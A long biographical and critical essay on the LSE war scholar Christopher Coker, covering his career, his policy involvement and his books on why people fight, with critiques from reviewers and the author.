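# Christopher Coker: LSE Scholar of War, Culture and Technology

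## Education and teaching at the London School of Economics

Christopher Coker (28 March 1953 – 5 September 2023) was a British scholar of international relations who taught at the London School of Economics (LSE) from 1982 to 2019. He wrote about 27 books. The early ones deal with defence policy and Cold War alliances. Most of the later ones deal with why people fight, what fighting means to them, and how new weapons change that meaning. He drew on novels, poems and philosophy as readily as on strategic theory, which is unusual in his field and much of why people still read him.

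Two of Coker's former doctoral students, Michael John Williams and Christopher Ankersen, edited *Coker on War* (Hurst, 2026), a volume of essays on his work. In comments printed with the book, Anthony King, who holds the chair of war studies at Exeter, describes Coker's writing as "literary, imaginative and allusive", and the military historian Hew Strachan says he found him "sometimes infuriating but always illuminating". Publishers choose such comments to sell books, so Strachan's "infuriating" is probably more informative than the praise.

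### Cambridge, Oxford and three older scholars

Coker was an only child from Wellington in Somerset. His father was a banker, and Coker spent much of his early life in Africa, partly in Northern Rhodesia (now Zambia). His interest in war began with family stories, according to *Christopher Coker*, an obituary by Rune Henriksen, a security adviser who also studied at LSE. Coker's parents and grandparents had fought in the two world wars.

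Coker read history at Trinity College, Cambridge, and took a starred First, a distinction above an ordinary First, in Part I of the degree. The Daily Telegraph's obituary, reprinted as *Professor Christopher Coker (1966-1972)*, adds that he was the outstanding history student of his year. He then went to Oxford for a doctorate.

Coker wrote his thesis, *Constructive engagement* (1981), about American policy towards South Africa rather than war, the subject of his later books. Librarians file the 346-page thesis under sanctions, South Africa and US foreign relations. "Constructive engagement" was a policy of influencing the apartheid government through contact and incentives rather than sanctions. Coker had already published an article on South Africa's strategic importance in December 1979, when he was 26. He returned to the subject in *The United States and South Africa, 1968-1985* (1986),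 which presumably grew out of the thesis, since its subtitle repeats the thesis's title.

Henriksen names three older scholars who, to his knowledge, influenced Coker early on. Sir Michael Howard, the leading British military historian of his generation, supervised Coker at Oxford. Howard's influence shows most clearly in Coker's books where Coker argues with him. Howard's *War and the Liberal Conscience* traced the long line of liberal thinkers who hoped to abolish war. Two decades later, Coker inverted the title for his own *War and the Illiberal Conscience* (1998).

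Hedley Bull was Coker's mentor at Oxford and, in Henriksen's account, more of a kindred spirit than Howard. Bull helped found the English School of international relations, whose members hold that states form a society with common rules even though no government stands above them. He counted war among that society's institutions because states use it to enforce rules and to stop any one power from dominating the rest. Coker's later refusal to treat war as a mere breakdown of normal life is consistent with this view, but Henriksen stresses the personal bond between the two men more than any doctrine.

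The third was Philip Windsor, a specialist in nuclear strategy at LSE. Coker took over Windsor's course, Strategic Aspects of International Relations, and developed it further. He seems to have admired Windsor's delivery as much as his ideas. In a blurb for Windsor's book *Strategic Thinking*, he praised its "deep insight, great humanity and imagination, and brilliant presentation". Henriksen thinks the words fit both men as speakers.

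### From lecturer to professor

Tributes to Coker are imprecise about his rank. LSE IDEAS, the LSE think tank he later helped to lead, describes him in its death notice, *Christopher Coker*, as a professor at the school for over 40 years. Engelsberg Ideas, an online magazine to which he contributed, says nearly 40 in *Christopher Coker, 1953-2023* (2023).

Neither figure can be right for the professorship. Coker began teaching at LSE in 1982, when the Department of International Relations had only two professors, Fred Northedge and Susan Strange. Nicholas Sims (2010), who taught there for 42 years, recalls in a memoir that the number did not rise above two until 1989. An older reference entry, *Coker, Christopher*, lists him as a lecturer. Around 2001 he was still a Reader, the grade just below professor. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Christopher Coker*, a contributor's biography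 from 2004, lists him as Professor, so he was promoted between about 2001 and 2004. By April 2012 he was also head of the department, according to the LSE biography copied in SourceWatch's *Christopher Coker*.

Coker retired from the chair in 2019, as LSE's *Professor Christopher Coker* confirms. He had taught for 37 years, the last 15 to 18 as a full professor. "Over 40 years" is accurate only for his whole time at LSE, including his work at LSE IDEAS up to his death.

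### Teaching war without a war studies department

LSE had no department of war studies, but King's College London, a few minutes' walk away, had one that Howard had founded. Windsor had taught strategy in LSE's International Relations department before Coker, and Sims lectured there on disarmament and arms limitation until 2006. Henriksen writes that Coker set up a "one-man insurgent War Studies department" there to challenge the one at King's, which captures the spirit of what he did but overstates how alone he was.

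The department also gave its staff considerable freedom. Sims does not discuss Coker, but he remembers colleagues who "never felt under pressure to conform" to one approach. With that freedom, Coker could teach realism, the theory that states chiefly pursue power and security, alongside Homer and Nietzsche.

Undergraduates and doctoral candidates from across the school came to his lectures. He spoke from a few scribbled notes and, according to his Telegraph obituary, used Tinkerbell and Britney Spears to explain the intricacies of war. He was openly conservative at a university proud of its radical past, although Henriksen says that his politics rarely showed in the lecture room. Fred Halliday, a professor in the same department, once publicly described him as a "Nietzschean right winger".

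The former student who reports that remark, writing in Daily Maverick (2023), thought it unfair, although he was a pacifist who disagreed with Coker about a great deal. His memoir has the best detail on how Coker dealt with students. The two talked for 30 years, in auditoriums and cafés and, from 2008, by email. Coker held that one could tell the story of humanity through conflict, and the student answered that trade was probably more important. Coker listened to students, and once turned something this one had said into a question on a graduate examination paper and bought him a cigar. In 1997 the student suggested that fiction and images could teach scholars how warfare had changed over two centuries. By his own count, this was one of only two times he told Coker anything that interested him. Coker published a book on war in fiction in 2014, but the suggestion may not have led to it, since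 he had been reading novels for his work long before.

Coker usually supervised students in his office, among totalitarian art, battlefield relics and figurines of dictators, and they often continued at a restaurant on campus. Williams and Ankersen both wrote their doctorates under him, as did Terence McNamee, who later edited the journal of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London. Coker supervised a wider range of topics than his books would suggest. LSE's *recently completed phd theses* lists him as the supervisor of a study of how Brazil promoted biofuels as a tool of foreign policy. Henriksen's LSE thesis, *Does the West still need warriors?* (2009), was closer to Coker's own subjects. In it, Henriksen distinguished warriors, who have a personal commitment to mastering and experiencing war, from the much larger number of soldiers who do not.

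Almost all the testimony about Coker as a teacher comes from friends and former pupils, who had good reason to be kind just after his death. Better evidence came three years later, when Williams, Ankersen, McNamee and Henriksen each wrote a chapter of *Coker on War*.

### A "phenomenologist of war"

Henriksen calls Coker a "phenomenologist of war". Phenomenology is the branch of philosophy that studies experience as it appears to the person who has it. A phenomenologist of pain, for example, would study what being in pain is like and how it changes a person's experience of the world, rather than the nerves involved.

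Applying this idea to war sets Coker apart from most of his colleagues. Scholars of international relations generally explain why states go to war by looking at the balance of power, domestic politics or failed bargaining. Coker wanted to know what war is like for the people in it, and why some of them find it worth the risk. Henriksen says he aimed to understand both what made men go to war and the "life affirming features" that sustained them at the front. He therefore used the *Iliad* as evidence, because it shows much more about what courage feels like to a soldier than a table of battle deaths does.

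The label is Henriksen's, and it describes an attitude more than a method. Coker called himself a political scientist and told readers of Engelsberg Ideas that he was not a historian. His publisher nevertheless introduced his last essay, *Debating the Future of War*, by calling him one of the seminal historians of modern warfare. His admirers had trouble classifying him. Their confusion reflects a real difficulty, because a claim about what war means to those who fight is much harder to test than a claim about how often states fight, and a well-chosen poem can make a weak claim persuasive.

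### The break of the early 1990s

In his late thirties Coker had to stop writing because repetitive strain injury made his hands feel as if they were covered in chalk. He went on sick leave and spent hours watching the 1991 Gulf War on television. The French philosopher Jean Baudrillard claimed that this war had not taken place, meaning that audiences had seen a managed spectacle instead of a war. It seemed unreal to Coker too. He came to think that the easy victory had lulled the West into believing it had beaten war itself, as well as the Iraqi army.

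Henriksen treats the sick leave as the turning point in Coker's work, after which he returned with a "fresh and extremely widened and ambitious perspective". Coker's publications support this. He published *Reflections on American Foreign Policy Since 1945* in 1989 and a short work on a treaty limiting conventional forces in Europe in 1991. His next book, in 1994, was *War and the 20th Century: A Study of War and Modern Consciousness*.

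Illness and television may not be the whole explanation. The Cold War ended in the same years, and with it the confrontation between NATO and the Warsaw Pact that had supplied much of Coker's material. Any specialist in the Atlantic alliance would have needed new questions by 1992, and the break seems to have given Coker time to choose unusual ones.

### The books in outline

Henriksen divides Coker's books into three phases. Through the 1980s Coker wrote fairly conventional studies of British and American foreign policy, the Atlantic alliance and superpower competition, as well as several books on southern Africa that Henriksen does not mention. In the 1990s he turned to the meaning of war in the twentieth century. The last phase begins with *Humane Warfare* (2001), where Henriksen finds Coker's voice more distinct. While most specialists focused on Iraq and Afghanistan, Coker doubted the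 promises of counterinsurgency and wrote about China, technology and the prospect of post-human war, in which machines alter or replace the soldier. Towards the end of his career he tried to consider war as a whole, above all in *Why War?* (2021).

The usual total for all this is 27 books, and International Politics' *The Christopher Coker Prize*, the page for an annual award in his memory, has the same number. Others put it at nearly 30. A count by title reaches 30, but only with short works included, among them *Empires in Conflict* (2003), which the Brenthurst Foundation's *Christopher Coker* lists as a monograph. Twenty-seven is therefore a reasonable figure for the books proper, and "nearly 30" is no mistake. (The 27 items under his name in LSE Research Online's *Coker, Christopher* are a coincidence, since they include articles and a book review.)

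### "The human thing" and the nature of war

Coker took one of his central ideas from Thucydides, the Athenian general who wrote a history of the fifth-century BC war between Athens and Sparta. Thucydides expected his work to stay useful because human nature would lead to similar events again. He called this constant *to anthrōpinon*, literally "the human thing", and used the phrase for human conduct in general. Coker applied it to war, meaning that war belongs to human beings and has helped to make them what they are. On this view, people cannot give up war as they might a bad custom, because it is bound up with their loyalties, their stories and their idea of courage.

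He also relied on the distinction between the nature and the character of war, which strategists draw from Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer whose *On War* was published in 1832, after his death. The nature of war is what all wars have in common. In every war, two sides use violence to impose their will on each other for political ends, amid passion and chance. The character of war is how people fight in a given age, with its weapons, armies and rules. The way a drone crew fights in Ukraine has almost nothing in common with the way a line of musketeers fought at Waterloo, but Clausewitz would still have recognised it as war.

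Most strategists use the distinction between war's nature and its character to reassure people that a new weapon changes only the character. Coker's reading of Thucydides weakens that reassurance. If war is the human thing, its nature depends on humans doing the fighting and deciding, so a weapon that took over both would change war's nature too.

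## Defence institutions, LSE IDEAS and his death in 2023

For more than 40 years, Coker put his views to soldiers and officials by lecturing, writing pamphlets, sitting on committees and, late in life, helping to run a think tank. As far as his published biographies show, he never worked for a government or an army.

### NATO, RUSI and the defence colleges

Biographies of Coker usually mention that he was a NATO Fellow in 1981. The fellowship was a research award. NATO (1999) said it had started the programme in 1956 for citizens of member countries, to promote research leading to publication on subjects of interest to the alliance. A committee chose the fellows. NATO (1995) counted 26 awards that year for work on the alliance's common interests, and the 1999 total was 54. Coker received his award in the year of his Oxford thesis on South Africa and two years before his first book, *US Military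 Power in the 1980s*, so it may have helped him to take up the alliance as a subject.

His tie to RUSI, the London defence think tank, was closer and lasted much longer. He served two terms on its Council and, as RUSI recorded after his death, sat on the advisory board of its journal. Two of his books on the Atlantic alliance appeared in a RUSI series in the 1980s. In the 2000s the journal's assistant editors kept a half-joking whiteboard list of great names, including Clausewitz and Thucydides, that they meant to strike out of any manuscript, but they exempted Coker.

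One contributor to his memorial page went further and credited him with saving RUSI when it was in great danger. The Telegraph obituary repeats this without identifying the contributor or the danger, and RUSI's own notice does not mention it, so the claim is hard to assess.

Most of his contact with serving officers came through lectures. According to a biography published by the Belgrade Forum, he lectured regularly at the Royal College of Defence Studies in London, the NATO Defence College in Rome, the National Institute for Defence Studies in Tokyo and a security centre in Geneva. LSE IDEAS also lists defence colleges in the United States and Singapore. Such colleges mostly teach mid-career officers and civil servants whom their governments expect to promote, so a visiting lecturer can reach people some years before they make policy.

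Coker held visiting fellowships at the Tokyo institute, the Norwegian and Swedish defence colleges, the Rajaratnam School in Singapore and the political science department of Chulalongkorn University in Bangkok. The last two belong to civilian universities.

His informal advice is the hardest part to trace. According to the Martens Centre, a Brussels think tank that published a paper of his on Russia, he advised two bodies close to the Conservative Party, the Centre for Policy Studies and the Institute for European Defence and Strategic Studies (IEDSS). The centre also says he helped draft the party's defence platform for the European Parliament elections of 1996. He may well have done this work, but the date is wrong, because Britain held those elections in 1994 and 1999.

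### Quarrels with both parties

Coker had Conservative connections, but he criticised governments of both parties, starting with Labour. In 1986 he accused the former prime ministers Harold Wilson and James Callaghan of misleading their own party about nuclear weapons. Their governments had developed new warheads for Polaris, Britain's submarine-launched missile, and had done the groundwork for buying its successor, Trident, at a cost of £10 billion. Yet they held only one Commons debate on nuclear weapons, while Margaret Thatcher held four within a few years of taking office.

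The comparison is good, if a little unfair. Labour was bitterly divided over the bomb, so its leaders had good reason to keep quiet, whereas Thatcher could expect her own party to approve.

In a 1988 paper for the IEDSS, Coker wrote that defence should have been "an eminently suitable case for treatment" by a reforming prime minister, but that Margaret Thatcher had let events trap her. He charged her government with dragging its feet as NATO headed towards a world without nuclear weapons, and with protesting helplessly while France and West Germany pooled their resources. It also boasted, he wrote, of a special relationship with Washington that was ending in "a quiet and unspectacular parting of the ways".

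His 1989 paper, *Who only England know*, took its title from a line of Kipling's about people who have never seen their country from outside. Coker accused Thatcher of reducing foreign policy to personalities and of falling back on myths to confirm her prejudices against the European Community. He wrote that Britain was "no longer a significant player on the international stage".

The forecast about Washington has held up poorly. British troops fought beside American ones in the Gulf in 1991 and in Iraq in 2003, and by 2007 Coker himself explained Britain's part in the Iraq war by its need to maintain the alliance.

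His best surviving polemic is *Six Battalions Short of an Army* (Coker, 1993), a *Spectator* article about John Major's defence cuts. It opens with a company that offered, during the Crimean War, to capture Sebastopol by an agreed date and to pay compensation for every day it overran. The government turned the offer down, but Coker suspected that Major's government might have accepted it.

He conceded that Britain could not go on running NATO's rapid reaction force, an ocean-going navy, a nuclear deterrent and a garrison in Northern Ireland all at once, and that the Ministry of Defence wasted money on surplus bases and overheads. But he objected that ministers planned to cut another £3 billion from the budget over three years without first deciding what the forces were for. Private flying schools were already training cadets, private companies were playing the enemy in naval exercises, and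 manufacturers, including foreign ones, could bid for £1.2 billion of maintenance work on warships, planes and tanks. He asked why Britain should not hire German troops to police Ulster.

With these jokes he was arguing that an army depends on an ethos that a market cannot supply, and that a government that judges soldiers by unit costs will erode it. He later developed this argument into books. He expected the wars of the 1990s, fought by angry minorities and suppressed nations, to demand more of the old military virtues than the Cold War had. He now credited Thatcher, whom he had criticised harshly in 1989, with understanding that the services were not a business.

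Coker offered little evidence for his argument. He cited 111 Norwegian soldiers in Somalia who resigned over pay a month before their contracts ran out, then in half a sentence accused Ukrainian, Pakistani and French peacekeepers of gun-running, drug-dealing and black-marketeering, with no source for any of it.

RUSI published his two later policy monographs. *Empires in Conflict: The Rift between Europe and the United States* came out in 2003, the year the invasion of Iraq split the allies. In *Rebooting the West* (2009), he described a West in poor shape, facing a resurgent Russia and a rising China, and argued that it needed a new idea of itself as well as new policies. He thought talk of freedom and spreading democracy had become less persuasive, and that without something better the West might stop inspiring its own citizens as well as everyone else. The monograph offers more diagnosis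 than practical guidance for officials. He had made a similar case at book length in *Twilight of the West* (1998).

### The reply to Blair aboard HMS Albion

On 12 January 2007 Tony Blair gave his last speech on defence as prime minister, on the vehicle deck of HMS *Albion*, an amphibious warfare ship berthed at Devonport. The audience of about 400 included many members of the armed forces. President Bush had just decided to send some 20,000 more American troops to Iraq. RUSI, which hosted the speech, invited Coker and Paul Rogers, professor of peace studies at Bradford, to respond. Coker was there to represent broadly the Conservative point of view, and Rogers Labour's.

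Blair argued that Islamist terrorism was as threatening as early revolutionary communism and might take a generation to defeat. He said Britain could step back to leading on climate change and poverty and leave fighting to others, but he did not want it to. Soon afterwards, Rogers (2007) objected in *Tony Blair's long war* that the prime minister had admitted no mistakes and had not mentioned the human cost of Iraq, where 3.7 million people had become refugees. Rogers thought the war on terror was winning recruits for al-Qaida. He also warned that two huge new aircraft carriers and a replacement for Trident would commit Britain to the world role Blair wanted for decades, whatever later governments wanted.

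Coker was also critical, but a colleague from RUSI remembered him taking a quite different approach and praising Blair. Coker explained that the prime minister had understood how the Bush administration saw the world, and therefore that the invasion of Iraq was inevitable. He said this left Britain to decide only whether to join, which it would do to preserve the alliance and moderate American power. Blair, who by then heard few kind words about himself in public, thanked him privately.

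It was a sly compliment, because Coker's explanation did not depend on Iraqi weapons of mass destruction, Blair's grounds for taking the country to war. Anyone on that deck who followed the reasoning through would have concluded that British soldiers had gone to Iraq mainly so that an ally would not have to go alone. Coker tended to describe decisions to powerful audiences in terms the decision-maker would accept, and let the listeners find the uncomfortable part for themselves.

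The drawback of this method is that readers can mistake such a sympathetic explanation for a defence. The obvious question in January 2007 was whether Britain had moderated American power at all, and Rogers's list of what had gone wrong suggests that it had not moderated it much.

### LSE IDEAS

Michael Cox, a professor of international relations, and Arne Westad, a historian of the Cold War, founded LSE IDEAS in 2008, building it out of the Cold War Studies Centre they had opened at LSE in 2004. Engelsberg Ideas wrongly credits Coker with leading the establishment of LSE IDEAS. McKeil (2018) describes the founding in detail in *A Short History of IDEAS* and thanks Coker among those who helped with the history, so Coker presumably had the chance to object. A report from the time, Times Higher Education's *London School of Economics* (2008), also has Cox and Westad at the head of the new centre.

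Coker sat on the academic advisory board of LSE IDEAS for years and took on a larger role in 2014. He and Gordon Barrass, a former member of the Cabinet Office's Joint Intelligence Committee, started a project that year called Global Strategies, to bring military and technological questions into the think tank's work. They invited Whitehall officials, officers and politicians to lectures and to discussion dinners, where they could talk to academics unofficially. In 2015 the project studied the threat from Russia's new military and political strategies, ahead of the government's defence review. The project was probably Coker's most direct way of reaching policymakers, although private dinners leave little record of their influence.

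Cox, who had run IDEAS alone since Westad left for Harvard, invited Coker to become co-director in 2018, a year before Coker retired from his chair. Cox then stepped down and, in the LSE IDEAS annual report for 2019–20, named Coker and Chris Alden, a specialist on Africa and the global South, as his successors. Tributes call Coker both "director" and "co-director", but he always shared the job, first with Cox and then with Alden, who became sole director after Coker's death.

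The Telegraph's obituarist saw an "entrepreneurial streak" in Coker in these last years and reports that he raised money very successfully, but gives no sum. According to its own news list, LSE IDEAS announced a visiting chair in 2019, the Engelsberg Chair, which the historian Margaret MacMillan later held. In 2020 it added a fellowship on Pakistan's foreign policy and a partnership with the Jagiellonian University in Kraków. It is impossible to tell from outside how many of these were Coker's doing rather than his colleagues'.

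His part in the Rațiu Forum is clearer. In May 2019 IDEAS agreed to set it up with the London-based Rațiu Family Charitable Foundation, which sponsored it, and the foundation's partner centre in Turda, Romania. The Rațiu Centre for Democracy's *Rațiu Forum* describes a plan to pay scholars of Romania and its neighbours to work in London, Turda and Cluj, and to organise conferences and student trips. Coker hoped the forum would spread knowledge of Romania in Britain and put Romanian opinion-makers in touch with informed opinion there. He had earlier been president of the Centre for Media and Communications of a Democratic Romania. The Telegraph calls him the forum's director, while LSE IDEAS credits him only with supporting its creation. Nicolae Rațiu, who chairs the family's foundations, remembered working with him on it for almost five years.

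That same month, Coker gave a keynote lecture on whether Europe was splitting in two at the forum's partner conference in Cluj. He argued that eastern and western Europeans profess the same values but turn them into different norms and institutions because their national histories differ. According to LSE IDEAS, he concluded that nobody could deal with the rift without admitting this. The argument overlaps with *The Rise of the Civilizational State*, which he published the same year.

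### Death, two prizes and a book

Coker spoke at the Cluj conference in June 2023, and Austin (2023) lists him among its contributors in *The Return of History*. In July he sent his last essay to his publisher. He died in Malta on 5 September, aged 70.

Two prizes are named after Coker. The journal *International Politics*, which he had long supported, gives £500 each year to the author of its best paper on strategic studies. The first winner, in December 2023, was Jeffrey Michaels, for a paper on how NATO came to treat China as a priority. According to LSE IDEAS's *International Politics Journal Awards the Inaugural Christopher Coker Prize* (2023), Michaels was then a fellow at the NATO Defence College in Rome, where Coker used to lecture. The Rațiu Forum later renamed its history prize after Coker. It had started the prize in 2021 to encourage young researchers from Romania and the region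 to study contested parts of the past.

*Coker on War*, edited by Williams and Ankersen, came out in September 2026. It has 312 pages, with a foreword by Cox, ten chapters and an epilogue by Caroline Kennedy-Pipe. Most chapters cover one of Coker's themes. Antulio Echevarria writes on Coker's reading of Clausewitz, Antoine Bousquet on the warrior, David Ucko on war as risk management, and Yee-Kuang Heng on the possibility of war with China. Others deal with humanity, philosophy, strategic thinking, dystopia, the civilisational state and the decline of the West.

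Hurst prints seven admiring comments from other scholars, but no independent review seems to have appeared by early December 2026. In one comment, King calls the contributors the colleagues "who knew and loved him best", and that also fairly describes nearly everyone who has assessed Coker's career so far. They agree in their tributes that he influenced soldiers and policymakers, but none of them names a decision that a minister or general made because of him.

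## Why people fight: his books on war, culture and the West

Coker's books of the 1980s, such as *NATO, the Warsaw Pact and Africa* (1985), deal with the aims and rivalries of states. From the early 1990s he increasingly wrote about the people who fight and why they agree to. For nearly thirty years he argued that war gives them things they value and struggle to find in peacetime, above all status and a cause worth dying for. He also thought that Western countries, unlike their rivals, were forgetting this.

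### The liberal conscience and humane war

Coker began with *War and the 20th Century* (1994), on what war had meant to the people who lived through that century. He was harder on liberals in *War and the Illiberal Conscience* (1998). According to a summary on the bookselling site Bookbot, he concluded that conscience no longer spurred liberal societies to act and now "makes cowards of us all", a phrase from *Hamlet*. The charge fit the decade of Rwanda and Srebrenica, when Western governments watched massacres they might have stopped. It looked less secure in 1999, when NATO bombed Serbia for 78 days over its treatment of Kosovo's Albanians and lost nobody in combat.

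In *Humane Warfare* (2001), Coker examined this new way of fighting, in which Western governments tried to spare their own soldiers and, as far as they could, enemy civilians. He worried about what would become of war and of soldiers once one side no longer expected to risk anything. In his review of Richard Ned Lebow's *Why Nations Fight*, Coker (2011) argued that removing the risk to soldiers had revived war while making it post-heroic. A government can start a war more easily if voters don't expect its soldiers to die, but soldiers who face no risk have no occasion to show courage.

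This diagnosis fitted Kosovo much better than it fitted the next two decades, when nearly 7,000 American service members died in Iraq and Afghanistan.

### The warrior ethos

Coker published "The Unhappy Warrior" in the *RUSI Journal* in December 2005, when the Iraq war was two and a half years old and going badly. In it he defended the warrior ethos, the code of courage, honour and sacrifice by which soldiers understand what they do. He drew on Hollywood films, Greek and German philosophers, psychoanalysts, two American poets and Clausewitz. He applied this argument to the war on terror in *The Warrior Ethos* (2007).

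He had already used the underlying idea in 1993, when he argued against John Major's defence cuts that a government cannot buy courage at the market rate. An employee may reasonably leave after weighing the pay against the danger, but a warrior stays because leaving would mean becoming someone else.

In principle the ethos also restrains soldiers, since a man who fights for honour risks losing it if he shoots a prisoner. Coker wanted that restraint, and in *Ethics and War in the 21st Century* (2008) he argued that Western countries should keep to the traditional rules even against terrorist groups.

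In practice, honour does not reliably restrain soldiers. Achilles, the model for later warriors, cuts the throats of twelve Trojan captives at his friend's funeral. In 2020 an official Australian inquiry led by Paul Brereton found credible information that special forces soldiers had unlawfully killed 39 people in Afghanistan, and partly blamed a "warrior culture" in their units. Soldiers who think they are superior to other soldiers may decide that the ordinary rules don't apply to them.

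Much of what Coker knew about warriors came from novels and poems. In *Men at War* (2014) he discussed characters from the *Iliad* to *Catch-22* and sorted them into warriors, heroes, villains, survivors and victims. Such characters may show what fighting feels like to one person, but they are poor evidence of how common that feeling is. Homer, for example, wrote great speeches for Achilles but gave the ordinary soldiers who sailed with him almost nothing to say.

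### Tinbergen's four questions

Coker's most systematic account of why people fight borrows its plan from Nikolaas Tinbergen, a Dutch ethologist (a scientist who studies animal behaviour) who shared a Nobel Prize in 1973. Tinbergen thought that a full explanation of any behaviour had to answer four separate questions. Take the black-headed gull, which carries broken eggshells away from its nest. One can ask how the habit evolved in gulls, what sets it off in a particular bird, how it develops as the bird grows up, and what good it does. (It hides the chicks, because the white inside of a shell attracts predators.)

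In *Still ‘the human thing’?*, Coker (2018) examined people's willingness to die for territory in war. The article grew out of a lecture in honour of Kenneth Waltz, the theorist who sorted the causes of war into human nature, the state and the system of states. Coker wanted to update the part about human nature.

On the origins of war, Coker sided with Thomas Hobbes, who thought life without government was violent, against Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who blamed property and agriculture for corrupting people. He reasoned that early humans migrated partly to find resources they would not have to defend, and that war began when there was nowhere left to flee. Fighting for land made sense only when the energy it saved outweighed the risk of injury and death. He also took from Montesquieu the idea that once the weak had learned to organise a defence, they could organise a raid.

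Coker called war "the default mode", which is odd because he also said that people fought when they had run out of places to go. He mentioned a view that the first stone tools, 2.6 million years old, were quite possibly weapons, although most archaeologists think their makers used them for butchery.

Specialists support part of his account. Glowacki, Wilson and Wrangham, in *The evolutionary anthropology of war*, find considerable evidence that men form coalitions to win and defend the resources they need to reproduce. But they trace war to several evolved tendencies, such as hostility to strangers and loyalty to one's own group, rather than to a single instinct. These tendencies respond to circumstances, so peace can emerge where neighbours gain more from each other than from fighting. The anthropologist Douglas Fry goes further and denies that war is inevitable, according to Mullins's review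 of his collection *War, Peace, and Human Nature* (2013).

Coker used the poet Edward Thomas to address Tinbergen's question about mechanisms. When asked why he had enlisted at 37, Thomas picked up a handful of English earth and replied, "literally for this". (Coker dates the exchange to 1917, but Thomas joined up in 1915.) By Thomas's time, Coker argued, romanticism and nationalism had turned the defence of land into the defence of an idea, and people pick up such ideas from stories. He claimed that stories keep war going once it exists, by supplying heroes to copy and by making cruelty beautiful, but he did not think that the Greeks went to war because they had read Homer. He quoted Mark Twain's joke that the American South had caught "Sir Walter Scott disease" from novels about chivalry. He added that people could equally talk themselves out of war by telling different stories.

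He was not always careful with the stories. He compared Thomas to the shell-shocked veteran in *Mrs Dalloway*, who went to save an England "which consisted almost entirely of Shakespeare's plays". Virginia Woolf's sentence continues with a Miss Isabel Pole, walking in a square in a green dress. Woolf was gently mocking a young man in love, but Coker left out the end of her sentence and used the rest as evidence that literature leads men to enlist.

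Coker used historical development as his version of what Tinbergen called ontogeny. Thomas fought for a nation-state, and Coker explained nationalism as an outgrowth of tribalism. A tribe relies on kinship, while a nation uses flags, rituals and sacred stories to bind people to an extended family they are asked to die for, though they will never meet most of its members. Coker's account is persuasive, but he answers a different question from Tinbergen's. Biologists use "ontogeny" for the development of a behaviour within one individual's lifetime. For war, that would mean finding out how a particular child becomes an adult who will die for a border, and Coker's history of states leaves out the schooling and drill that account for much of that change.

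Coker started from Tinbergen's definition of function, the contribution a behaviour makes to reproductive success, and concluded: "The function of war is to serve itself." His example was the suicide bomber. The sociologist Rodney Stark had argued that believers value a religion more when it demands more of them. A bomber who dies for a religion therefore strengthens it, gives the group a hero, and inspires others to do the same. War persists because it keeps drawing new recruits in this way, whether or not they benefit.

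### *Why War?* and its critics

Coker gave each of the four questions a chapter in *Why War?* (2021), his last book, and added one on the future. According to the summary on Hurst Publishers' page for the book, his thesis is that war will end only when it has exhausted its evolutionary possibilities. The Telegraph's obituarist read it differently, writing that the capacity for war would last until human beings reached the end of the evolutionary road. Coker gave some support to both readings, writing that war keeps outgrowing the age that produced it, but also that it might become truly dysfunctional "only when there has been a change of human nature".

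Either version is very hard to test. A century of peace would not refute it, because a defender could always say that war had more forms to come.

Reviewers in military circles liked the book. The historian Wayne Lee, in The Strategy Bridge's *A Year in #Reviewing* (2022), called it an "impressive synthesis" and noted that it revisits, more briefly, subjects Coker had already treated at length. Malcolm Murfett, in *The Human Thing*, was equally impressed and depressed. Ed Wyatt, a risk analyst and former British soldier writing in Wavell Room's *Reflections on War* (2023), found the argument convincing and not deterministic, since Coker admits that enthusiasm for military service has fallen in many countries. But Wyatt thought the chapter on historical development lost focus in a long account of weapons, and he suspected Coker of writing some lines to be quoted.

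The peace researcher Peter van den Dungen (2022), in *Book Review*, was much less friendly. He objected that Coker explained war only through individuals and left out states, arms manufacturers and the weakness of international institutions. He found almost no research on peace in the book's bibliography of about 350 titles, and was puzzled that a professor of international relations did not mention Waltz. Coker had built his 2018 article around Waltz, so he must have left him out of the book on purpose, and the book is weaker for it. A taste for heroism cannot explain why Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia in July 1914, though it may explain why a young man enlisted that year.

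Van den Dungen also suggested that Coker should have chosen Jan Tinbergen instead of his brother Nikolaas. Jan, an economist who also won a Nobel Prize, spent much of his career working on how to prevent war.

The anti-war campaigner David Swanson (2022) was scornful throughout and sometimes unfair, but he made two good points. One was that Coker ran together the claims that war is inevitable and that it is beneficial, when either could be true without the other. In 2018 Coker had said that war could succeed in spreading without helping people at all, but in *Why War?* he wrote that it had been one of the most effective ways of improving humanity's "future fitness". Perhaps war once helped the groups that waged it but is no longer useful. If so, people have a good reason to give it up, which is a more hopeful conclusion than Coker's.

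Swanson also pointed out that governments don't have to draft people to eat or make friends. If war met a deep human need, armies should find volunteers more easily than they do. Wyatt admired the book but raised the same problem, noting that many soldiers are conscripts.

### The existential and metaphysical dimensions

Coker returned to the appeal of war in his last essay, which he finished in July 2023. He argued that politics alone cannot explain that appeal, and named two other dimensions.

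Coker used "the existential dimension" to mean what fighting does for those who fight, who may feel more powerful and more alive. He thought this had probably drawn many young men and women to Syria to join Islamic State. Art is also part of this dimension because it turns suffering into something people want to hear about. Coker traced the urge back 45,000 years to cave paintings discovered in Indonesia in 2017, although the paintings found there that year show pigs and a hunt, not war.

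The metaphysical dimension is sacrifice, the willingness to die rather than to kill. Coker believed this makes war sacred to soldiers and civilians alike, and that no state or armed group could fight without it. He said the war in Ukraine showed this very clearly. The war partly supports his view. Ukrainians volunteered in great numbers in February 2022, but their government also barred most men aged 18 to 60 from leaving the country.

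Coker also drew support from Rebecca Solnit's *A Paradise Built in Hell*, which describes the joy people often feel when they help each other through a disaster. But most of the disasters in the book are earthquakes, explosions and floods. If these can bring out the heroic self, people do not need a war for it, so the book is better evidence against Coker's view than for it.

### The dispute with Steven Pinker

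Coker wrote the essay partly to argue against the psychologist Steven Pinker. He said that Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now*, had treated war as largely of historical interest and pandemics as probably finished. To show that most of the world had never escaped war, Coker counted the wars of 2001–19 using two Wikipedia lists. The total is printed as "06", presumably a misprint for a much larger number.

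Pinker's main argument in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) was that a person's chance of dying by violence had fallen over thousands of years, though he warned that the decline had not been smooth and might not continue. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he put battle deaths at 22 per 100,000 people a year during the Korean War and less than 0.5 between 2001 and 2011, before rising to 1.5 in 2014 because of the war in Syria. The remark about vaccines that Coker held against him comes from a passage on bioterrorism and is much narrower than a claim that pandemics were over.

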